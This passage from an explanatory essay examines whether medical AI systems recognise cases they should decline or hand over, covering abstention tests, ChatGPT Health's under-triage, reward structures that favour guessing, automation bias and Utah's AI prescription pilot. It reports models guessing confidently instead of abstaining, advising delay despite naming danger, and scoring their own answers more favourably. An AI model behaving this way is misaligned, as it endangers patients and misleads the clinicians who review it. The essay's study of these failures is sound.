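| "I need assistance" | 20% | 25% |

In the other cases GPT-5.2 chose one of the wrong answers. All three wordings would protect the patient from a wrong answer, but it chose "None of the above" about twice as often as "I don't know". It chose the request for help, the option closest to handing the case over, least often. The average over all 17 models followed the same order.

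Then Guo and colleagues offered the models "None of the above" and "I don't know" together. They told the models to choose the first if they could confidently rule out every answer and the second if they were not certain enough to decide. Only four of the 17 models shifted from wrong answers towards "I don't know", and not by much. On the real cases, the models chose a wrong answer 71% of the time on average and "I don't know" 5% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases on all three sets of questions.

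Several models gave more wrong answers when "I don't know" was added to the list of options. GPT-5.2's wrong answers rose by 3% on the real cases but fell by 2% on the American exam questions. It answered only 400 questions from each set, so changes this small may be noise. There is much stronger evidence that the models almost never chose "I don't know".

The test has a weakness when "I don't know" is the only way to reject the listed answers. Suppose a model works out that the patient has lupus, but lupus isn't on the list. Every available answer is then false, including "I don't know". "None of the above" would be the honest reply, and GPT-5.2 did give it more often when it was offered. Choosing a treatment for the wrong disease is still the worst available reply, but some of these errors may reflect exam technique more than a failure to recognise limits.

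Guo and colleagues measure how often a model finds the right answer when there is one and how often it declines when every answer is wrong. They call the first rate minus the second the *humility deficit* and find that it grows with the size of the model. This is partly a result of how the deficit is calculated. A model that guesses blindly among four options is right 25% of the time and declines 25% of the time, so its deficit is zero. A larger model that gets more answers right will have a bigger deficit unless its rate of declining rises by as much. The finding still matters, since it means that the ability to answer has grown faster than the ability to decline, but it doesn't mean that small models are safer.

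### Harder questions, same confidence

A generalist should abstain more often as cases get harder. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compared physicians with language models on this. Five language models answered 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians and nine language models then marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. The physicians all marked answers to the same 200 questions, divided up the rest, and rated the difficulty of each question.

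| Share of answers on which the marker abstained | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with the physicians' majority verdict more closely than the other seven models did. Each marked all 19,000 answers without abstaining, which their accuracy did not justify. On the 200 shared questions, Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the majority about 12% of the time and GPT-5.4 Mini about 15%. An individual physician disagreed with the other nine about as often as Gemini did. The two models that abstained most were the smallest and least accurate, and Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

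The contrast with the physicians is probably somewhat exaggerated. The physicians decided which questions were hard, so a neurologist puzzled by a question about skin disease might both rate it as hard and abstain. They also differed a lot in how often they abstained, and on the hardest questions a quarter of them did so more than 41% of the time. The task was marking rather than diagnosis, and everyone could see the flashcard's own answer, which gave the models less reason to abstain. Philipp and colleagues also ran the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed.

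The same pattern appears in tests where the models had to answer for themselves. Guo and colleagues expected models to abstain more often on the complicated real cases than on exam questions, but they abstained less often. Reasoning step by step raised the average abstention rate by 8.5 percentage points on the Indian exam questions but only 2.4 on the real cases. The American internists in Meyer and colleagues' study also lost little confidence on harder cases, so doctors set a low standard here, though they met it in the German study, at least.

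None of these three studies tested the strongest recent models. The newest OpenAI models they tested were GPT-4.1 (Machcha and colleagues), GPT-5.2 (Guo and colleagues) and GPT-5.4 Mini, a small version (Philipp and colleagues). None tested GPT-5.5, which gave MAI-DxO its best results, or any version of Anthropic's Claude. Newer models may be better at judging when to abstain, but higher diagnostic accuracy alone wouldn't show that they are.

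### Naming the danger and advising a wait

Multiple-choice questions don't closely resemble what a worried person asks when deciding whether to go to hospital. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. A month later, Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of its advice in *Nature Medicine*. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. This gave 960 responses.

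ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* 52% of the emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the case required. It recognised classic emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But it told patients with failing breathing or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) to see a doctor within a day or two.

In one asthma case, the chatbot listed early signs that the patient's breathing was about to fail, but still advised waiting. In the first section's terms, it identified the danger but failed to act on it. Heather Ryan made the same kind of mistake with her patient's tender stomach. More knowledge of asthma would not have helped, because the chatbot's reply already contained the relevant knowledge.

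When a friend or relative played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds that it would give a different recommendation also rose nearly twelvefold, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. GPs listen to relatives too, and the Flemish doctors had good reason to worry when parents said that an illness was unlike earlier ones. But a friend's opinion that the symptoms are minor is much weaker evidence than that.

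The 52% figure depends on which cases the clinicians included, so it does not mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all real emergencies. The sixteen versions of each case are not independent, so a few cases that the system got wrong every time could raise the percentage a great deal. A set with more textbook emergencies, such as strokes, and fewer subtle ones, such as early respiratory failure, would have given a lower figure.

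OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people normally use the product, and that the company keeps updating the model. Both points are reasonable, because in a real conversation the chatbot can ask how fast the patient is breathing, or the patient can mention it later, and a newer version may do better, though someone would have to repeat the test to find out. But the first point depends on a conversation bringing out more information than a carefully written case contains, and there is evidence that it often brings out less.

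### What patients leave out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 people one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. The participants had to decide what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all language models from 2024, or whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

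| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a language model did no better than those who used their usual sources. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points between the two rows, although the models were the same.

People often left out important details of the scenario, at least in their first message, because they could not know which ones mattered. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice they received. Two people described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

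The rest was lost when participants interpreted the models' replies. The models often mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation, but usually among several others, and the participants did not pick it out. A GP would have weighed the possibilities and said which one to act on.

Here the participant had the decisive fact and would have supplied it if asked, whereas MedAbstain had removed it for good. The right response to an incomplete description is often a question, and a model that answers straight away has failed to recognise that it doesn't have enough information. A GP would ask when the headache began and whether it came on suddenly.

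When given every detail (the top row of the table), the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time but chose the right level of care only 56% of the time. ChatGPT Health's asthma reply shows the same gap in a single case. A high diagnosis score is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will send the right people to hospital.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with a real bleed around the brain might describe it more urgently, or be too ill to type. The models are also old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but what patients say will not have changed much. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients did better than people, and their results poorly predicted where people would have trouble, so a developer who relies on them could easily miss the problem.

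### Why training rewards guessing

Even a model that can solve the hardest cases in a medical journal can fail to say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a two-part explanation for this failure in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

A language model can infer facts that follow a pattern, but it has to memorise others, such as a stranger's birthday. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that has had only its initial training on text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong when asked for them. A single mention gives it too little evidence to tell the true date from other plausible ones. Much of medicine follows patterns, but the details of a disease known from one case report may have to be memorised, like a birthday.

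The second part of the argument attributes the confidence of these mistakes to how models are scored. Developers compare models on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, and the rest gave none.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 80 of 100 questions with four options each, and can only guess at the other 20. If it answers "I don't know" to those 20, it scores 80. If it guesses, it scores about 85 and makes about 15 errors. Developers who train for a high score will therefore end up with models that guess. Doctors take exams like this too, but they then go on to treat patients, and a wrong guess there can hurt someone.

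The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state the price of an error in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* might be 75% or 90%. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

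which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam. A GP who should refer at a 2% chance of error needs a *t* of 98%, and the penalty for a wrong answer is then 49 points. Ordinary medical exams, with no penalty at all, train for a threshold that would suit a patient to whom errors did no harm.

A comparison that OpenAI published with the paper shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. On a set of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so a clinic could not have relied on it, but it was far less dangerous than o4-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy.

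The argument fits the results of the abstention tests. A model that picks a treatment when every treatment is wrong is doing what a good exam candidate would do, and the instructions in MedAbstain mentioned no penalty for errors. Guo and colleagues blame a different stage of training, in which people rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce what they like. People may prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. Both explanations could be true, and none of these experiments tests one against the other. In either case, the problem comes from what developers reward, which they can change.

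Changing the reward will help only if the model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Otherwise, a penalty for errors would make it decline more questions whether or not it could answer them correctly, like the generalist who refers patients at random.

### Estimates that the user may never see

There is fairly good evidence that language models carry information about whether their answers are right. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so on a multiple-choice question it gives each option a probability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that for large models these probabilities matched how often the answers were right, when the question was suitably formatted. They also had a model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability it gave to "true" helped separate right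 answers from wrong ones.

In a third method, Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. A GP makes a similar judgement when deciding whether to treat a patient or refer them. The predictions worked well on the kinds of question used in training and carried over in part to other kinds. The stated probabilities were less accurate on those other kinds, however, and a generalist most needs them for unfamiliar cases. Kadavath and colleagues also found that replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem with medical questions four years later.

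Machcha and colleagues used a statistical method called conformal prediction to turn each model's probabilities into a list of answers long enough to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. Longer lists, which indicate more uncertainty, generally went with lower accuracy, though GPT-4.1 was sometimes an exception. The probabilities from many of the models that failed to abstain could therefore have been used to warn users. Such warnings would be far from precise, as Qwen's errors among its most confident answers showed.

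Later training can make these estimates less accurate. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) showed that the model's probabilities on exam questions matched its accuracy closely after the initial training, but much less closely after the training that made it a helpful assistant. This matters less for handover, which depends on how the answers are ranked by confidence, but a user who reads "95%" as a 95% chance of being correct will be misled.

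Another drawback of asking a model to check its own work is that it may favour its own answers. In the German study, five of the nine markers had also written some of the answers. Four of these five scored their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than models from other families scored the same answers. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, scored its own slightly lower. Philipp and colleagues found similar favouritism towards most answers from models of the same family, so a clinic that wanted a second opinion from a model would do better to use one from another developer.

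Users can't see the probabilities for many of the strongest models. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study because OpenAI doesn't release these probabilities. A clinic could ask such a model to state its confidence in words, or give it the same case ten times and see whether the answers agree. Researchers have tried both, but the results are hard to compare across models. Agreement also doesn't show that an answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time, as it well might with a feverish, listless toddler who has been sick twice.

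## What protects the patient when the generalist does not notice?

A GP or language model that is confident but wrong will not refer the patient to someone else, so the patient depends on other safeguards. Health systems built several around doctors long ago, and companies now put similar ones around medical AI. These safeguards don't depend on the generalist noticing the mistake, but they have their own weaknesses.

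### A scope fixed in advance

The simplest protection is a rule that keeps certain cases away from the generalist. A clinic might send every feverish baby under three months old straight to hospital, however well the baby looks. Unlike an alarm based on signs, this rule catches a baby whose dangerous infection looks like a cold. It works because anyone can check a child's age, but it sends many babies to hospital who are not seriously ill.

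In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose that such rules remove 150 patients before the generalist sees them, including 50 of the 100 out-of-scope ones. If the generalist recognises 80% of the 50 out-of-scope patients who remain, it misses ten, as many as the moderate generalist with its sensitivity of 90%. If it also hands over 5% of the 800 remaining in-scope patients, those 40 and the 100 in-scope patients removed by the rules make 140 needless handovers, compared with the moderate generalist's 90.

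Fixed rules do not protect patients whose dangerous conditions fall within the permitted scope. The girl with meningococcal disease is twenty months old, so a rule for young babies does not cover her, and a rule that sent every feverish child under five to the hospital would overwhelm it. Lists of danger signs cover older children, but they only help if someone notices the signs.

### A second reader

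In British breast screening, two trained readers examine each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. Suppose each reader misses 20 of every 100 cancers. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only four, so the second reader would catch 16 of the 20 that the first missed. But suppose 10 of the 100 cancers don't show on the mammogram. Both readers miss those 10, and each also misses 10 of the other 90, so about 11 cancers get past both and the second reader catches only about nine that the first missed.

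So a second reader helps most with mistakes that a colleague wouldn't repeat, such as lapses of attention. But a second GP who examined the feverish girl the same way would probably diagnose a virus too. A nurse who took off the girl's socks might do better, even with less training, because she would see something the GPs hadn't. Two language models with similar training may also share their mistakes.

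Having a second radiologist read every mammogram is expensive, so Lång and colleagues tested whether a computer could pick out the ones that need it. Their Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to the usual two readers or to a new arrangement in which a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest, with the program's results to help.

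Among the first 80,000 women, the new arrangement cut the number of readings by 44% and found 244 cancers, against 203 with the usual readers. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better guide to how many the readers missed than the number they found. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. The trial is good evidence that a machine can help decide which mammograms are worth a second reading, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that a machine can replace the first reader.

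### Comparing the machine with the clinician

Chow's rule in its simple form treats the clinician as always right, but a *learned deferral* rule estimates the clinician's chance of error as well. If the machine's chance of error is *e*ₘ, the clinician's is *e*꜀, and the clinician's time is worth *k* errors, then the case should go to the clinician when

*e*ₘ − *e*꜀ > *k*.

If the machine has a 20% chance of misreading a blurred X-ray and the clinician has a 30% chance, the machine should read it, even though its chance of error is high. If the chances for a clearer X-ray are 5% and 1%, the clinician should read it, as long as the clinician's time is worth less than the 0.04 errors this avoids on average.

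In 2023 Dvijotham and colleagues described a rule of this kind, CoDoC, in *Nature Medicine*. It works alongside an existing program that gives each image a score from 0 to 1 for the chance of disease. A hospital collects past cases and records the program's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each. CoDoC then compares how often the program and the clinicians were right at each score. If the clinicians were right more often between 0.3 and 0.6, for example, it sends new cases in that range to a clinician and leaves the others to the program.

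Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC, a system that chooses which cases to send to clinicians, on past British mammograms. Compared with the usual two readers, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' work by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5 to 15% with three of the five commercial programs they tried. Nobody treated patients according to its decisions, so the study doesn't show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the cases that CoDoC sent them.

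CoDoC does not use the image, which makes it easy to add to a program but means it can miss the program's confident mistakes. Suppose the program gives an unusual cancer a score of 0.02. Nearly every past image with that score was healthy, so CoDoC leaves the case to the program. If this form of cancer occurs once in 5,000 images, a hospital with 10,000 past cases has about two examples, far too few to change how CoDoC handles that score.

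The comparison also depends on who the clinicians are. A rule trained on experienced radiologists' decisions may send a case to a trainee who will get it wrong. In 2024 Tailor and colleagues proposed a method that adapts to a new clinician using a few of that person's decisions. This could improve the choice between machine and clinician, but those few decisions are unlikely to include a rare disease, so they still couldn't show which of the two would recognise one.

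### Machines that settle only the clearest images

Another approach is to let a machine report an image alone only when the image is almost certainly normal. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Plesner and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. They used a commercial program that issues a normal report when its confidence is high enough and otherwise leaves the X-ray to a radiologist. Specialists in chest imaging then decided which X-rays were normal.

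| | Program | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays recognised | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| X-rays with critical findings recognised | 99.8% | 93.5% |

The program achieved this by clearing few X-rays. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones (28%), which made up only 8% of all the X-rays in the study. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, one with a critical finding. Ten of the 130 X-rays it cleared were therefore abnormal, a selective risk of 7.7%, which is much higher than one might expect from a sensitivity of 99.1%.

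The risk is high partly because 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. If the program performed as it did in Denmark at a clinic where 200 of 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, it would clear about 224 normal X-rays and two abnormal ones, a selective risk of less than 1%. The comparison with radiologists may also be a little unfair, because a radiologist may deliberately leave a harmless old scar out of a report.

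A second study by Plesner and colleagues, from 2024, used a program that could clear more than half of the normal X-rays while recognising 98% of the abnormal ones. But its mistakes were on average more serious than the radiologists'. Plesner suggested that this was because radiologists know why the patient has come. A radiologist might miss a small shadow in a healthy person having a routine check, which is less dangerous than a program missing one in a smoker who is coughing blood. He concluded that a program that reports alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be as safe.

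In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the NHS, conditionally recommended DERM, a program that sorts photographs of suspicious moles, for use while hospitals gather more evidence. Such a program assesses only the mole photographed, whereas a dermatologist who examines the patient may notice a melanoma on the back that nobody had asked about.

### Reviewers who trust the machine

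In most current systems a person still checks the machine's answers, but a reviewer who expects the machine to be right may not look closely. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study in *Radiology*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms were and gave them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

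| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave the radiologists some protection, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They may have taken less care than usual because no patient depended on them.

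Reviewers can also miss a problem because a machine did not flag it. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms with marks from a program that highlights suspicious areas. Half of the sets showed cancer, and for half of those cancers the program's output was wrong. Another 19 readers saw the same mammograms without the marks. The readers who had the marks found fewer cancers, especially among those the program had failed to mark. A physician who reviews cases that a machine has already judged safe is in the same position.

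Making the machine more accurate doesn't ensure that the reviewer will catch its remaining errors, and could make the reviewer worse at catching them, because people tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. If a machine is wrong in one case in 200, a physician who reviews 100 cases a day will see an error every two days on average. High agreement with the machine doesn't show that the physician is paying attention, since one who approved everything without reading it would agree 100% of the time and one who caught every error would agree 99.5% of the time.

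Reviewers may also lose some of their skill. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies in Poland, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI system. Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without the system at the same clinics, they found them in 22.4%. The patients before and after may have differed, so the system may not have caused the whole decline.

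Clinics can reduce this reliance by having the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the machine's. They can also slip in cases with known errors, as Evans and colleagues did with old mammograms, and count how many the reviewer catches. Both methods take some of the time the machine was supposed to save.

### Giving the patient a way back

A GP who sends the feverish girl home can still protect her by telling her parents what to watch for and when to return. This is *safety-netting*, a term the GP Roger Neighbour introduced in 1987. He advised doctors to ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. Safety-netting works even when the girl looks exactly like a child with a virus, because her illness will change over the next few hours in ways a virus probably won't.

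Suppose that a share *r* of the patients whom the generalist misses come back in time. The share of all patients who come to harm from a missed case is then

*p*(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*).

The moderate generalist misses 10 patients in 1,000. If seven of them return in time, three come to harm, the same number as with a sensitivity of 97%. The GP makes no extra referrals to achieve this, though some patients with a virus will also come back because they are worried.

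How well this works depends on what the parents watch for. Thompson and colleagues studied 448 children with meningococcal disease (*The Lancet*, 2006). Leg pain, cold hands and feet or an abnormal skin colour appeared early in 72% of them, typically about eight hours into the illness. The classic signs, such as the rash and stiff neck, appeared after 13 to 22 hours, and the children typically entered hospital after 19. A GP who tells parents to look only for a rash may therefore lose several hours in which the child could be saved.

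All nine seriously ill Flemish children whom doctors did not refer at first reached hospital later. But the study counted only infections that led to a hospital stay, so it can't show whether other children never came back. It also doesn't show how many of the nine returned because of a doctor's advice.

Doctors don't always give this advice. In a 2019 study, Edwards and colleagues watched films of 318 British GP consultations. GPs gave safety-netting advice in about two-thirds of the consultations, but for fewer than half of the problems patients brought. Reassurance can also undermine the advice, since parents just told that their daughter has a virus may wait longer before they worry again.

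Returning helps only if someone looks at the case afresh. Emily Chesterton went back to her GP surgery, and the PA still missed the clot. Slow diseases make it harder for patients to know when to return. A person with early myeloma may have back pain that is no worse after a month, so advice to "come back if it gets worse" would not bring them in. A fixed appointment or a blood test would be better, but the practice has to make sure it happens.

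### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, Utah has been testing a system that combines several of these protections, an AI run by the company Doctronic that handles requests to renew prescriptions. Doctronic's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allows the system to renew only drugs on a list of about 190, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, such as strong, addictive painkillers.

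The system checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. It looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, then asks about the patient's health, side effects, allergies and other drugs. If it finds conflicting information or a safety concern, it passes the request to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

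Under the contract, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

In May the state published a data sheet on the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations, and considered the other escalations overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that the physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the 9% of renewals they did not approve.

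A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and disagreed with the first in most cases. For 97% of the renewals, at least one physician approved. The table shows how this changes the results for 1,000 requests, if the physicians' verdicts are correct.

| | First physician's verdict | Either physician's approval counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct renewals | 655 | 698 |
| Renewals that needed a physician | 65 | 22 |
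| Justified escalations | 193 | 193 |
| Needless escalations | 87 | 87 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 90% |
| False handover rate | 12% | 11% |

Escalating 28% of requests at random would have caught only 28% of those that needed a physician, so the system identifies them better than chance. But the right-hand column is biased in the system's favour, because the second physician could withdraw an objection to a renewal but not add one. Fierce Healthcare describes no second review of the renewals that the first physician had approved. In the left-hand column, some of the 65 were probably not dangerous, because they needed only a routine test result.

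Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget reports the number of cases. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so the results probably cover no more than about 250 patients. If they cover 250 requests, the first reviewer judged that about 64 needed a physician. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 63% to 84%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might have no reason to suspect it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This may mean the AI is about as good as a physician, but it also means a single physician's verdict is an unreliable standard. The state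 has since begun an independent evaluation.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and the physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But a physician still had to approve every renewal at that stage, so the absence of reported serious incidents is weak evidence of what the system would do alone.

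### The licensing board's objections

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because someone who keeps taking a drug without review may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The American College of Physicians raised a similar concern, that a refill request may be a chance to notice a worsening illness.

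The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the pilot and that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it went out. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the plan is to stop reviewing every renewal once the state considers the system safe. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects that human review then becomes occasional.

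The board's argument also points to a weakness of the drug list, which can exclude dangerous drugs but not patients for whom a normally safe drug has become dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives the example of a patient who takes a common type of antidepressant and was recently diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The prescription record would show only the antidepressant, so if the patient doesn't mention the diagnosis, the request looks like any other.

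A full health record might reveal what the generalist missed, so the Office considered making access to one compulsory. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and record the reason if they refuse. The Office argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with equally little information, and about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The Office conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness. Whether to make access compulsory depends on how patients who get an imperfect renewal compare with those who would otherwise go without their drug, and the pilot has not yet made that comparison.

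The list itself needed correcting, even though several clinical experts had reviewed it before the launch. According to the memorandum, it excluded drugs that require routine laboratory tests. But after criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the Office proposed requiring recent laboratory results for patients on the list's blood thinners and on a diuretic called chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state's slides mention one drug removed from the list, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

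Doctronic hopes to expand the list again once it has shown that the system is safe. Matt Pavelle, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company would like to add some injectable diabetes drugs. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after its approval with much less scrutiny than it faced at first.

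The other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company can tune the system to approve more of the requests that physicians thought it had escalated needlessly. Unless the system also gets better at telling requests apart, this would lower both its sensitivity and its false handover rate. The state told TechTarget's readers in its data sheet that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

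### Checking a sample of the renewals

In the final phase, the main check on the renewals that the system approves is a random sample. Of every 1,000 requests, about 720 would lead to renewals, and physicians would review at most 72 of them. If 65 of the renewals needed a physician, the sample would contain about six or seven of these, and the other 58 patients would get their drugs without anyone noticing. (Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in the second phase too, though the contract requires them to review all of them.)

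The sample is still useful, because six or seven disputed renewals in 72 would show that something was wrong, and the company could then correct it. A rare but dangerous mistake is much harder to find this way. If it happened once in 1,000 renewals, reviewers of a 10% sample would see one such mistake for every 10,000 renewals, by which time about ten patients would have received a dangerous drug. Even the patient in the sample might have been taking it for weeks before the monthly review.

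Doctronic would be more likely to catch missed problems if it reviewed more of the renewals for riskier drugs or older patients. The contract requires a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but the system has already flagged a problem in those. Doctronic also has a language model check every conversation, including those for renewals that nobody samples. But this model works from the same conversation as the first system, so it can't detect a diagnosis that the patient left out.

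### From renewing drugs to choosing them

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will also renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan exercises for women with pelvic floor problems, and Nolla Health will treat acne. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, and will use outside evaluators.

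The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay. Physicians will check prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before the prescriptions are sent, and those for the next 400 within about a week. After that, they will check at least 10% each month. August AI and Expect Fitness will need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

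But Nolla's system will issue first prescriptions, not just renewals. Patients scan their faces with an app and fill in their medical history, and the system grades the acne and picks one of eight creams or gels. The drugs carry little risk, so a wrong choice will rarely do much direct harm. The harder problem is recognising whether a patient's acne is mild to moderate, as the pilot requires. Doctronic's system can check a drug's name against a list, but Nolla's has to assess this from a face scan.

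Expect Fitness raises the same difficulty with more at stake. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), its program diagnoses patients from their answers to a questionnaire and drafts exercises to match. Physical therapists will review the plans at first. Pelvic pain usually has a harmless cause, but it can come from an ovarian tumour. If the questionnaire reveals nothing unusual, the therapist will see a reasonable set of exercises for a common complaint.

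## How could anyone show that the recognition works?

Suppose a hospital tests a medical AI system on 300 out-of-scope cases, picked at random from those it would meet in practice, and the system hands over every one. A system that misses 1% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of handing over all 300, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So the hospital can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the system misses no more than about 1% of them.

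More generally, if nothing goes wrong in *n* cases, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains it for surgeons, quoting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done a new operation 30 times without a death can't rule out a death rate of 10%.

A clinic that tests the system on patients as they arrive will wait a long time for 300 out-of-scope cases.

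| Kind of case | Frequency | Patients needed for 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope for the generalist with 1,000 patients | 1 in 10 | 3,000 |
| Serious infection among the acutely ill Flemish children | 1 in 185 | about 56,000 |
| A single rare condition | 1 in 10,000 | 3 million |

A GP with 144 consultations a week would see 3,000 patients in about five months and 3 million in 400 years. A popular chatbot might see 3 million people in a few weeks, but somebody would have to find out what was wrong with each of them.

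Even these numbers are too small for a fair test. A system that misses 0.5% of cases, half the limit, has a 22% chance of missing none in 300. If it misses one, the hospital needs about 470 cases to support the same claim, and if it misses two, about 630.

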